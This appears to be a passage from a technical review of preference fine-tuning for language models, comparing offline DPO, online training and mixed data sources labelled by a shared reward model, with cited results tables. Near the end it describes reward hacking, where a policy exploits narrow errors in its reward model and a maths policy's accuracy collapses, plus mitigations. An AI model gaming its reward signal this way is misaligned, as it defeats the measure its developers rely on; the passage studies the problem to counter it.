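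Swamy and colleagues argue that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction to produce such a route.

Neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need less data to learn them. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs. The second stage of training then uses computation, rather than more human data, to work out the complicated policy that follows from that rule. Offline training has to find the complicated policy directly from the pairs, and many policies fit those pairs without being optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove, again under idealised assumptions, that offline training would match online training if it considered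 only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by learning the reward first.

This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality. The preference for simple rewards comes from how networks learn, and the policy learns it from the labels, which add no human judgement.

Shi and colleagues construct a small mathematical case that makes the difference explicit. The true reward depends on only k of d features, and the dataset has n pairs. The error of a reward model designed to look for a few relevant features shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log(d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. DPO loses the advantage because a policy writes one token at a time, so the probability of an early token must account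 for everything that might follow it. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large, reward models also learned preferences better than DPO did when they had fewer pairs.

The explanation predicts that online training will lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the policy had to summarise each post in at most two words, which leaves little to plan. Online training improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point. This fits the prediction, although two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve.

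In the second task, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the words of a summary match a particular human-written one. To judge a summary, a model needs the human-written version, and a model that has it can copy it out. Online training didn't raise the score, but a second pass of offline training raised it slightly, so there was still room for improvement. However, a reward model that can't learn the true reward would give poor labels under almost any theory, so this is a weaker test than it appears.

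The online advantage should also disappear with unlimited preference data, because the pairs alone would then determine the right policy and the scorer's simplicity would no longer help. But the gap of 10 to 12 points did not noticeably shrink as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation needs far more data than they had. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested. Their explanation would be weakened if the gap persisted with very large datasets, or if there were a large online advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than writing.

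In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of the argument. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. If DPO's implied reward were a poor judge because the policy must also learn to generate, that reward should have failed on this task. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, even though the policy behind it produced no correct cycles.

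They also prove why this can happen. The implied reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, so a policy can give right answers higher implied rewards than wrong ones while both remain very unlikely. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a million attempts, a policy can give every correct answer an implied reward β higher than that of any incorrect answer and still produce a correct answer fewer than three times in a million.

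Razin and colleagues instead blame the implied reward's dependence on the exact wording of the training answers. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one set of words can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning.

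Reliance on wording could explain why policies are less accurate when used as judges, which weakens one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence. It doesn't explain their results on two-word summaries. It also doesn't show that generating is as easy to learn as judging, and the Hamiltonian policy is an example of a model that judges well but can't generate.

### Why it matters whose answers get the labels

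Simple rewards can't be the whole explanation, because the timing of the labels also matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training on four datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers, and its best results beat those of offline training on every dataset.

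They then saved every pair that the online run had generated, along with the scorer's labels, and trained a new policy offline on the same pairs in shuffled order. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers had to come from a policy close to the current one, but not necessarily the current one itself.

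This seems to conflict with Swamy and colleagues' account, because if the main benefit came from the scorer's simple reward, the shuffled labels should have provided most of it. But the shuffled data nearly matched online training on pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers. It also matched online training when Tang and colleagues trained the policy only to imitate the winning answers, which suggests that the order of the data matters more for losses that lower the probability of rejected answers.

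Tang and colleagues found that offline training helped most when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. They also generated pairs from a strong, fully trained online policy and had the gold model label them, but offline training on these pairs only slightly improved the starting model. Pairs with a large difference in quality didn't help much either.

In these experiments, offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly, yet the online policies wrote better answers. An offline policy can learn to tell apart two answers that it would never write, whereas a label on two of a policy's own likely answers directly affects what it will write next.

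Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that fresh samples from the policy help more when the policy has to move further. In one test, the true reward was highest for the shortest possible answers, which the reference policy rarely produced. The policy improved faster when each update used fresh samples, even though the reward model had been trained on offline pairs. In another test, the reward was highest for answers of about the average length, which the reference policy already produced often, and fresh samples made little difference. The benefit was largest when the preference data was heavily skewed towards short answers.

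Their explanation is that the policy moves in steps. At first, it might write mostly long answers and a few shorter ones. The scorer's labels make the shorter ones more common, so the next batch contains some that are shorter still. Fixed pairs don't change as the policy does. But every step depends on the policy sometimes writing something better than usual, and on the scorer labelling it correctly, which becomes harder as the answers move away from the scorer's training data. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) accordingly describes online preference training as reshaping what a policy already produces more than broadly extending it. For example, a scorer that identified Hamiltonian cycles perfectly would be little use to a policy that never finds one, because all the policy's answers would be wrong.

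### Sampling from the scorer's ideal policy

An earlier method tries to get some of the benefit of online training in a single round. DPO estimates the optimal policy for the learned reward, so ideally its training pairs would come from that policy, which doesn't exist yet. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, approximate it by filtering the starting model's answers:

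1. Sample 64 answers to a prompt from the starting model and score them.
2. Accept each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the answers not yet accepted.
3. Continue until there are 8 accepted answers.
4. Pair them up, label each pair with the scorer, and train the policy on the results.

The acceptance rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If the top score is 2 and β is 0.5, the method accepts an answer scoring 1.5 about 37% of the time, one scoring 1 about 14% of the time, and one scoring 0 less than 2% of the time. A very small β keeps only the highest-scoring answers, as best-of-N does, and a very large one accepts everything, so choosing β means deciding how far to trust the scorer. Liu and colleagues tried four values from 0 to 5, and 0.5 worked best.

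*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes this approach as closer to online training than ordinary DPO, though not fully online. The pairs come from an estimate of the policy that training should produce, but the method doesn't refresh them as the policy changes.

Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs, using DPO's loss each time. A language model compared the resulting answers with reference answers, and human raters chose the best of the three policies' answers:

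| Training pairs | Reddit: automated win rate | Reddit: raters' choice | Dialogue: automated win rate | Dialogue: raters' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled offline pairs | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Starting model's answers, labelled by the scorer | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| Answers from rejection sampling, labelled by the scorer | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

Rejection sampling came first everywhere. On Reddit, the automated judge slightly preferred the policy trained on scorer-labelled samples (the middle row) to the one trained on human pairs, but human raters chose the first only half as often as the second. Labelling the model's own answers was not enough by itself to please people, and an automated evaluation alone would not have shown this.

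The scorer in the automated comparison had 11 billion parameters and the policy only 770 million, so the labels may also have passed on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. When Liu and colleagues used a policy as large as the scorer, rejection sampling's advantage over DPO on Reddit fell from 4.1 points to 1.0, though at that size both policies won about 85% of comparisons. On the dialogue data the advantage stayed at about 17 points, so the scorer's greater size can't explain most of the gain there.

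## Putting both sources on one scale

When a developer trains on offline pairs and the policy's own pairs together, both sets of labels have to reflect the same standard. Two separate reward models can't guarantee that, even if both are accurate. Only score differences matter under Bradley–Terry, so one model might score typical answers around 2 and another around 12. If the first model scores an offline answer at 2 and the second scores the policy's answer at 11, you can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

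A single scorer puts all the answers to a prompt on one scale. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* justifies its use of a reward model partly on these grounds, because its answers came from several datasets and models and sorting them by quality required a single measure. Under the right conditions, a common scale also gives DPO the same best policy whether offline pairs make up 10% or 90% of the training data.

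### Why the mixture can be irrelevant

Take one prompt x. Suppose that each pair of answers y and y′ carries the scorer's Bradley–Terry probability that y is better, q = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), instead of a simple winner and loser. If m is again the gap between the policy's implied rewards, here for y and y′, DPO's loss on the pair is

loss = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m).

The argument has four steps:

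1. The derivative of this loss with respect to m is σ(m) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when σ(m) = q, which means that the policy's gap m equals the scorer's gap r(x, y) − r(x, y′).
2. One policy achieves this on every pair at once. It is the optimum of the standard reinforcement learning objective, whose implied reward differs from r(x, y) only by a term that cancels in every gap.
3. The total loss is a weighted average of the losses on the pairs, and the mixture of sources sets only the weights. A policy that minimises every term also minimises any weighted average of them.
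4. No other policy does as well if the pairs include every answer and connect them all. If there are pairs comparing A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C follows by addition. Once all the gaps are fixed, the probabilities are too, because they must sum to one.

This common optimum is only as good as the scorer, since the proof never uses people's real preferences. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a policy that can match every gap. If the policy can't match them all, the mixture determines which gaps it fits best.

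With limited data, the choice of pairs affects how quickly training approaches the optimum. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n labelled pairs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the pairs chosen. In one simulation, the reference policy strongly favoured a few answers. Choosing pairs according to that policy's probabilities gave poor results that barely improved with more labels, while results from uniformly chosen pairs did improve. A policy's own samples can repeat the same few comparisons, which is one reason to keep offline answers in the data.

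### Winner-and-loser labels

The mixing experiments below all record only a winner and a loser, which sets q to 1. A score gap of 0.1 (a 52% chance of winning) then gets the same label as a gap of 5 (a 99% chance). No finite policy gap minimizes the loss anymore, so the final gap depends on when training stops and how often the pair appears.

Suppose training takes small gradient steps from a gap of zero and no other pair interferes. By the time one pair reaches a gap of 2.2, a pair that appears twice as often has reached 2.9, regardless of the scorer's gaps. If the scorer's probabilities were used as labels instead, each pair would settle at the scorer's gap, and the more frequent pair would get there sooner.

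Drawing each winner at random with the scorer's probability would restore the common optimum, given enough draws. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that under Bradley–Terry labels, which are drawn this way, the best policy gives some probability to every answer in the data that the reference policy can produce, because every answer sometimes wins. This guarantee does not cover answers that lose every comparison.

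*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives DPO's optimum without assuming Bradley–Terry. If π_w is the distribution of winning answers and π_l the distribution of losing ones, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β).

If an answer is twice as common among winners as among losers, the formula multiplies its reference probability by 2 at β = 1 and by 1,024 at β = 0.1, before rescaling. The mixture matters because it affects how often each answer wins or loses. The formula assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently, which is unrealistic when a scorer picks the better of two answers, but it does describe the case where all the winners come from one source and all the losers from the other.

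### Conflicting labels

The common optimum also disappears if the offline pairs keep their human labels while the scorer labels the policy's pairs, and the two disagree. Suppose people prefer detailed answers to brief ones 88% of the time, but the scorer gives the detailed answer only a 27% chance. A policy that treats detailed answers alike, whoever wrote them, can't satisfy both. Its best gap depends on the average label, and so on the mixture:

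| Share of pairs with human labels | Average label for the detailed answer | Policy's best gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 39% | −0.44 |

At 20%, the gap is negative and training favours brief answers. A developer who adjusted the ratio to save on labelling would also change which answers the policy learns to produce. Replacing the human labels with the scorer's removes the conflict, but the scorer's tendency to score brief answers higher then affects all the data.

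Mixed labels may not fit any single set of scores. People might prefer A to B while the scorer prefers B to C and C to A. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) call the independence from sampling "fragile" because it relies on Bradley–Terry. They mainly study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum depends on how often each answer appears even when Bradley–Terry holds. They also construct preferences that violate Bradley–Terry but still rank the answers consistently from best to worst. Under these preferences, changing the sampling rates can put the best answer anywhere in the policy's ranking except last.

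### Four answers from two sources

The data can also fail to cover some answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that a DPO update leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. The proof treats each answer separately. In a real network, training on some answers also changes the probabilities of answers outside the data, and there are no labels to check those changes against.

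A less obvious failure occurs when the data contains every answer but never compares an answer from one source with an answer from the other. Suppose the data compares offline answers A and B, whose correct scores are 2 and 0, and separately compares the policy's answers C and D, whose correct scores are 1 and −1. Both gaps are 2, so the first answer in each pair has an 88% chance of winning.

We can't tell from these two pairs whether A is better than C. Adding 3 to the scores of both C and D would put C well above A without changing either label. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses the same construction in a general setting. When no chain of comparisons connects two groups of items, shifting one group's scores can reverse the order between the groups without changing any observed comparison.

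With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer a 25% probability, the best policy for the correct scores gives A 64%, B 9%, C 24% and D 3%. A policy that gives A 10%, B 1%, C 78% and D 10% has the same DPO loss, because the log-probability gap within each pair is the same. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, gradient descent from the reference policy ends with A and C at 44% each, because it raises both by the same amount. The scorer rates A above C, but this has no effect because no pair compares them.

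A pair comparing A with C would settle the matter, but it would also expose a different kind of error. Suppose the scorer likes the policy's style and overrates both C and D by 1.5, giving them 2.5 and 0.5:

| Pair | Correct gap | Chance that the first wins | Gap with the error | Chance with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| C against D | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| A against C | 1 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |
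| A against D | 3 | 95% | 1.5 | 82% |
| B against C | −1 | 27% | −2.5 | 8% |
| B against D | 1 | 73% | −0.5 | 38% |

The error cancels when both responses come from the same source, so a developer who checked only those comparisons would find nothing wrong. When the responses come from different sources, two of the four comparisons reverse. The best policy for the scorer's labels now produces C or D 62% of the time instead of 27%. The odds in favour of the policy's own style are too high by a factor of 4.5 at β = 1 and by a factor of more than 3 million at β = 0.1.

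Cross-source pairs therefore make the common scale useful, but they also make training depend on its accuracy. Pairs within a source are unaffected by a constant error, but they don't determine the balance between sources. They are still affected if the scorer overrates C more than D.

### SimpleMix

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested whether combining offline and on-policy data works better than using either alone. Their main experiment used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the offline data were two existing answers written by other models, and the on-policy data were new answers written by the starting model. The same reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, labelled both sources, replacing UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels. They then ran DPO on offline pairs, on-policy pairs or an equal mixture, keeping the total number of pairs the same.

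They repeated the comparison with HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model and dataset | Before DPO | Offline | On-policy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.52% | 14.23% | 15.17% | 20.64% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.52% | 14.74% | 15.26% | 21.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.36% | 27.87% | 27.28% | 29.41% |
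| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.36% | 24.81% | 25.09% | 29.12% |

The mixture beat the better single source every time, by 1.5 to 5.9 points. It also beat two methods that combined the sources in more complicated ways. On average across eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, it led the better single source by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

The two sources helped with different tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy training beat offline training by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Answer length didn't explain the pattern. Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data helps most where answers are objectively right or wrong, and offline data where people may reasonably prefer different answers. AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts, divided into 16 categories, so the category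 results are less certain than the overall results.

An equal split beat the other ratios tested for both models. Under the ideal conditions of the derivation, the ratio wouldn't affect the final policy. The result doesn't contradict the theory, because these runs used winner-and-loser labels and made a single pass through limited data, but it does show that the theory is a poor guide to choosing a ratio.

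Offline answers may help because many come from stronger models, not because using many models makes the answers more varied. Li and Khashabi tried to get variety from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone, but the win rate fell. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered it from 26.9% to 26.2%, and asking for an answer unlike the previous ones lowered it to 21.4%. The scorer also gave these more varied answers lower scores, averaging about −10.8 compared with −3.4 for the mixture.

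Li and Khashabi's filtering experiment supports this. They selected between 10% and 50% of the offline pairs by the two answers' total score, their probability under the starting model, the gap between their scores, or how dissimilar they were. Total score worked best at every size except 50%. Combining the top 40% of offline pairs with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved on the unfiltered mixture.

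Filtering by total score relies on scores being comparable across prompts, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure this because it only compares answers to the same prompt. A pair may have a high total because its answers are good or because the scorer gives high scores to that kind of prompt, so the filter may have selected for certain prompts as well as for good answers.

It is also unclear whether the mixture paired answers from different sources. Li and Khashabi describe it both as the union of the two datasets and as drawing winning and losing answers from either source. If both answers in each pair came from the same source, scoring all of one source's answers too high or too low by the same amount would not have changed the labels.

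### Pairs that cross sources

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately built cross-source pairs in *AIR*. For each prompt, they collected four answers from the starting model, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, and four from other models. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 9 without seeing the others. The researchers then trained policies on four kinds of data with the same distribution of score gaps: offline pairs only, on-policy pairs only, pairs from a pool of one on-policy answer and four offline ones, and pairs that each compared one on-policy answer with one offline answer.

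The last kind, in which every pair had one response from each source, did best. Across six benchmarks, it averaged 1.38 points higher than offline pairs alone and 2.56 points higher than on-policy pairs alone. He et al. suggest that such pairs keep the data relevant to the policy while contrasting its answers with outside ones.

The benefit depended on each source winning some of the time. In a further test, He and colleagues kept the equal numbers of on-policy and offline answers but made one source win every pair:

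| Training pairs | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Cross-source pairs, either source can win | 29.39 |
| On-policy answer always wins | 23.37 |
| Offline answer always wins | 15.88 |

The last figure is slightly below the starting model's average of 16.87. When the source predicts the label perfectly, the policy can reduce the loss by learning which model wrote an answer, without learning what makes it good. A shared scorer could produce labels like those in one of the failed conditions if it overrates one source enough for that source to win nearly every cross-source pair. He and colleagues created those conditions by selecting high-scoring winners and low-scoring losers, so they didn't measure how large a scoring error would have this effect.

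*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports an apparently contrary result. One experiment paired fixed, high-quality winning answers with losing answers from the current policy. On UltraFeedback, this raised Tulu-3-8B-SFT's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. Supervised training on the winning answers alone reached 35.8%, which is consistent with the paper's proof that the two methods are nearly equivalent when β is small.

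The results probably differ because these losing answers changed during training, while those in *AIR* came from a fixed set. As the policy comes to resemble the winners, its new losing answers do too, so training on them changes it less. With fixed losers, training keeps moving the policy in the same direction. If the losers come from the reference policy, the formula for DPO's optimum gives a policy that matches the distribution of winners at β = 1, but one that greatly exaggerates whatever distinguishes the winners from the reference policy at β = 0.1. The two experiments also used different winning answers and benchmarks, so this explanation remains untested.

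A procedure in the same paper uses a shared reward model to label cross-source pairs without deciding the winner in advance. For a chosen share of prompts, it samples eight answers from the starting model and scores them with the reward model used to build the offline dataset. It then pairs the best one with the offline winner and labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Because the scores directly determine the label, overrating the policy's style by 1.5 points would reverse every comparison that the offline answer should have won by less than 1.5 points.

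In the paper's mixing experiment, the winning answers stayed the same at each quality level, so the policy's answers were used as the losing answers. Using on-policy data for 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality winners, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with lower-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With high-quality winners, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

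### Mixing within an answer

Another approach, *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), combines the sources inside each answer. A stronger model writes the first few tokens, usually two to eight, and the policy writes the rest. The reward model ArmoRM scores five such answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.

The method relies on good openings leading to good answers. ArmoRM's scores for the first 100 tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers had a correlation of 0.81 with its scores for the full answers. Some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which inflates the correlation.

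With ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were:

| Training answers | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's | 46.9% | 35.1% | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Policy's own | 48.1% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Stronger model's opening, policy's continuation | 50.6% | 37.9% | 71.9% | 60.8% |

For Gemma-2-9B, the combined answers scored nearly as high as the stronger model's (0.150 compared with 0.151) and were almost as typical of the policy as its own answers. Scores kept rising as the openings lengthened to about 50 tokens, but the answers became less typical of the policy. Win rates were highest with openings of about ten tokens or fewer.

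Both answers in each pair came from the same combination of models, so a constant error in how ArmoRM scores that style would cancel out, but an error that favoured some openings over others would remain. In one example, the policy alone refused a request to describe a specific event, but with the opening "A few years ago" it described one in detail and scored higher, though the score doesn't establish that the event happened.

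### What these experiments leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of sharing a scorer, because each used a single scorer for all the sources it compared:

- In *SIMPLEMIX*, the Skywork model labelled the offline, on-policy and mixed data. No run kept UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels for the offline pairs or used a second reward model for the on-policy ones.
- In *AIR*, one language model marked the answers for every mixture. He and colleagues also compared two scorers, and the policy trained on a language model's marks did 1.4 points better on average than the one trained on Skywork's scores. But each scorer labelled all the answers in its own run, so this compares one shared scorer with another.
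- In *InCo-DPO*, ArmoRM scored the stronger model's answers, the policy's answers and the combined ones.
- In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the reward model that built the offline dataset also scored the on-policy answers. A side experiment found that selecting data with this reward model worked better than selecting it with a language model as judge, which again changed the scorer for everything at once.

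An experiment to test whether sharing a scorer helps would keep the answers and pairs fixed, and change only whether one scorer or two supplied the labels. The result would probably depend on how the pairs were built. If both answers in every pair come from the same source and the label records only the winner, the label depends on which answer scores higher, not on the scorer's zero point or the size of the gap. Two scorers that ranked answers the same way would then do exactly as well as one, so sharing could help only by preventing disagreements about what makes an answer good. If pairs mix sources, two scorers would first need to be calibrated against each other. A single scorer avoids that step but could still favour one source.

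## Why the scorer is less reliable on the policy's answers

A single scorer puts both sources on one scale, but it may be much more accurate on one than on the other. The scorer learned from the answers in its training pairs, and the policy's answers become less like those as the policy trains. Statisticians call this distribution shift. Collecting more pairs of the original kind may not reduce the scorer's error on the policy's answers.

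Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. The scorer is too simple to learn this, because it can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per 100 words. It trains on 10,000 pairs from the starting model:

- 9,800 pairs compare a 100-word answer with a 200-word one, and people choose the longer answer 73% of the time.
- 200 pairs compare a 400-word answer with a 500-word one, and people choose the longer answer 27% of the time.

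The setting with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss is +0.95 points per 100 words, which suits nearly all of these pairs. The policy then learns to write longer answers, until 90% of its pairs compare a 400-word answer with a 500-word one. The best setting for its answers is now −0.78, but the scorer still uses +0.95 and keeps rewarding extra length. A million more pairs from the starting model would only make the +0.95 estimate more precise.

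Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this argument in general form in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let θ₀ be the scorer's best parameters for the starting model's answers and θ* its best parameters for the current policy's answers. By definition, θ₀ has an expected loss at least as high as θ* on the current policy's answers, and the two losses normally match only before the policy has changed. More data from the starting model brings the trained scorer closer to θ₀ rather than θ*, so the policy's updates are wrong however much of that data there is.

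The argument depends on misspecification, meaning that no setting of the scorer's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If the scorer could represent the rise and fall in the example, a single setting would be best for answers of every length, and training on enough data would recover it. With limited data, such a scorer could still do badly on long answers because it was trained on so few. More data would fix that problem, but it would not enable a misspecified scorer to fit both groups at once.

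### Reweighting the old judgements

The correction that Ackermann and colleagues propose uses the existing human labels. It gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model, which wrote both answers. The probability that people prefer y⁺ doesn't appear, because it depends on the two answers and not on which model wrote them, so it cancels.

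In the example, the longer pairs make up 2% of the data but 90% of what the policy now writes, so each gets a weight of 45, while each of the others gets about 0.1. Refitting the scorer with these weights gives −0.78 without any new labels. But the 200 longer pairs carry 90% of the total weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 250 equally weighted pairs.

Refitting after every policy update would be too expensive, so the method works in stages:

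1. Fit the scorer to the labelled pairs and train the policy against it with PPO for 100,000 samples.
2. Compute each original pair's weight under the new policy, and retrain the scorer.
3. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty. The retrained scorer should be most accurate near this policy, so that is where the penalty should now hold it.
4. Reset PPO's optimiser and its value function, which estimates the expected reward, and train for another 100,000 samples.

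Shorter stages did worse, possibly because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset. With a 1-billion-parameter model, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training pairs and then judged how often the policy's answers beat the dataset's reference answers:

| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Two stages | Three stages |
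|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

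Only the first row averages three random seeds, and the gains on chat were small. In another run, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the pairs and judged the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three stages, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular gold model. In a longer run, the win rate levelled off at about 75% after five stages.

### How much the weights contributed

A language model's probability for an answer is a product over its tokens, so the raw weights are extreme. If the policy has become 10% likelier to write each of the 100 tokens in a pair of short summaries, the pair's weight is about 14,000. A handful of such pairs could determine the whole fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. If P is the pair's probability under the policy and P₀ its probability under the starting model, the weight becomes

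[P / (0.9 P₀ + 0.1 P)]^0.001.

This formula leaves very little of the correction. The fraction can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 1.002. If the policy has become 2.5 times less likely to write each of a pair's 100 tokens, the raw weight is about 10⁻⁴⁰, but the flattened weight is still 0.91. The retrained scorer must be close to one trained without weights.

The ablations also suggest that most of the gain came from elsewhere. These are single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries:

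| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value function and optimiser | 60.0% |
| PPO with the original scorer and a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points the two-stage method gained, and the remaining 1.1 are well within the variation between seeds. Exponents up to 0.03, which preserve more of the weighting, also beat PPO, but the win rate didn't rise consistently with the exponent. The ablations don't include a scorer retrained with equal weights. Such a scorer might help simply because its accidental errors differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit.

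The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny scorer, where no flattening was needed. The ordinary scorer became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. The statistical argument is sound, but the language model results are weak evidence that the method works because of reweighting.

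### Moving the policy to where the scorer is accurate

A follow-up by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supports this reading. They kept the reward model unchanged and only moved the KL reference at intervals. On the same summarisation task, this raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. The win rate rose 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and 16 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but didn't improve for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was already at 82.5%.

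No fixed penalty matched the results of moving the reference, although in theory moving it only weakens the penalty. Each stage multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so three stages have the same optimum as one stage with a penalty of β/3. After each reset, the gradient, which sets the size of the policy's updates, grew and then shrank once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the scorer's loss against the gold model's labels on the policy's current answers also fell. The scorer itself had not changed, but the policy had moved to answers that the scorer scored more accurately.

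The proposed explanation is that reward models have narrow peaks, where a trivial edit to an answer changes its score a lot. If real quality changes smoothly, at least one of those scores must be wrong. Large gradients indicate that the policy is on such a peak, so the paper also tests a direct penalty on the gradient's size. In one experiment, a small language model graded a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's answers to school mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy started at 37.5%. It fell to 1.9% after training with no penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

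The proof assumes continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't cover errors that are broad and smooth. A scorer that adds the same bonus for every extra sentence has no narrow peak, so small gradients would wrongly suggest that its scores are reliable. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they didn't observe it in their experiments.

### Two sources, one set of parameters

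The importance weights also require π₀, the probability of each offline answer under the model that wrote it. This is easy to compute when one known model wrote all the pairs, as in these experiments. But pooled preference datasets often contain answers from many models, some available only through a company's interface. Answers written by people have no such probability. So the correction often can't be computed for the offline half of a shared scorer's data.

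Weighted preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that Ackermann and colleagues used as a baseline, avoids the problem by weighting pairs according to the current policy's probabilities alone. But this weighting is correct only if the original model was equally likely to write every answer. The method did 3.3 points better than DPO with Pythia 1B on summaries and 3.1 points worse with Qwen 2.5 on chat.

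Even with perfect weights, a shared scorer that can't represent human judgement exactly may have to give up accuracy on one source of answers to gain it on the other. In the length example, the corrected setting of −0.78 is better for the policy's long answers, but it now scores 100 words above 200, which is wrong for 98% of the offline pairs.

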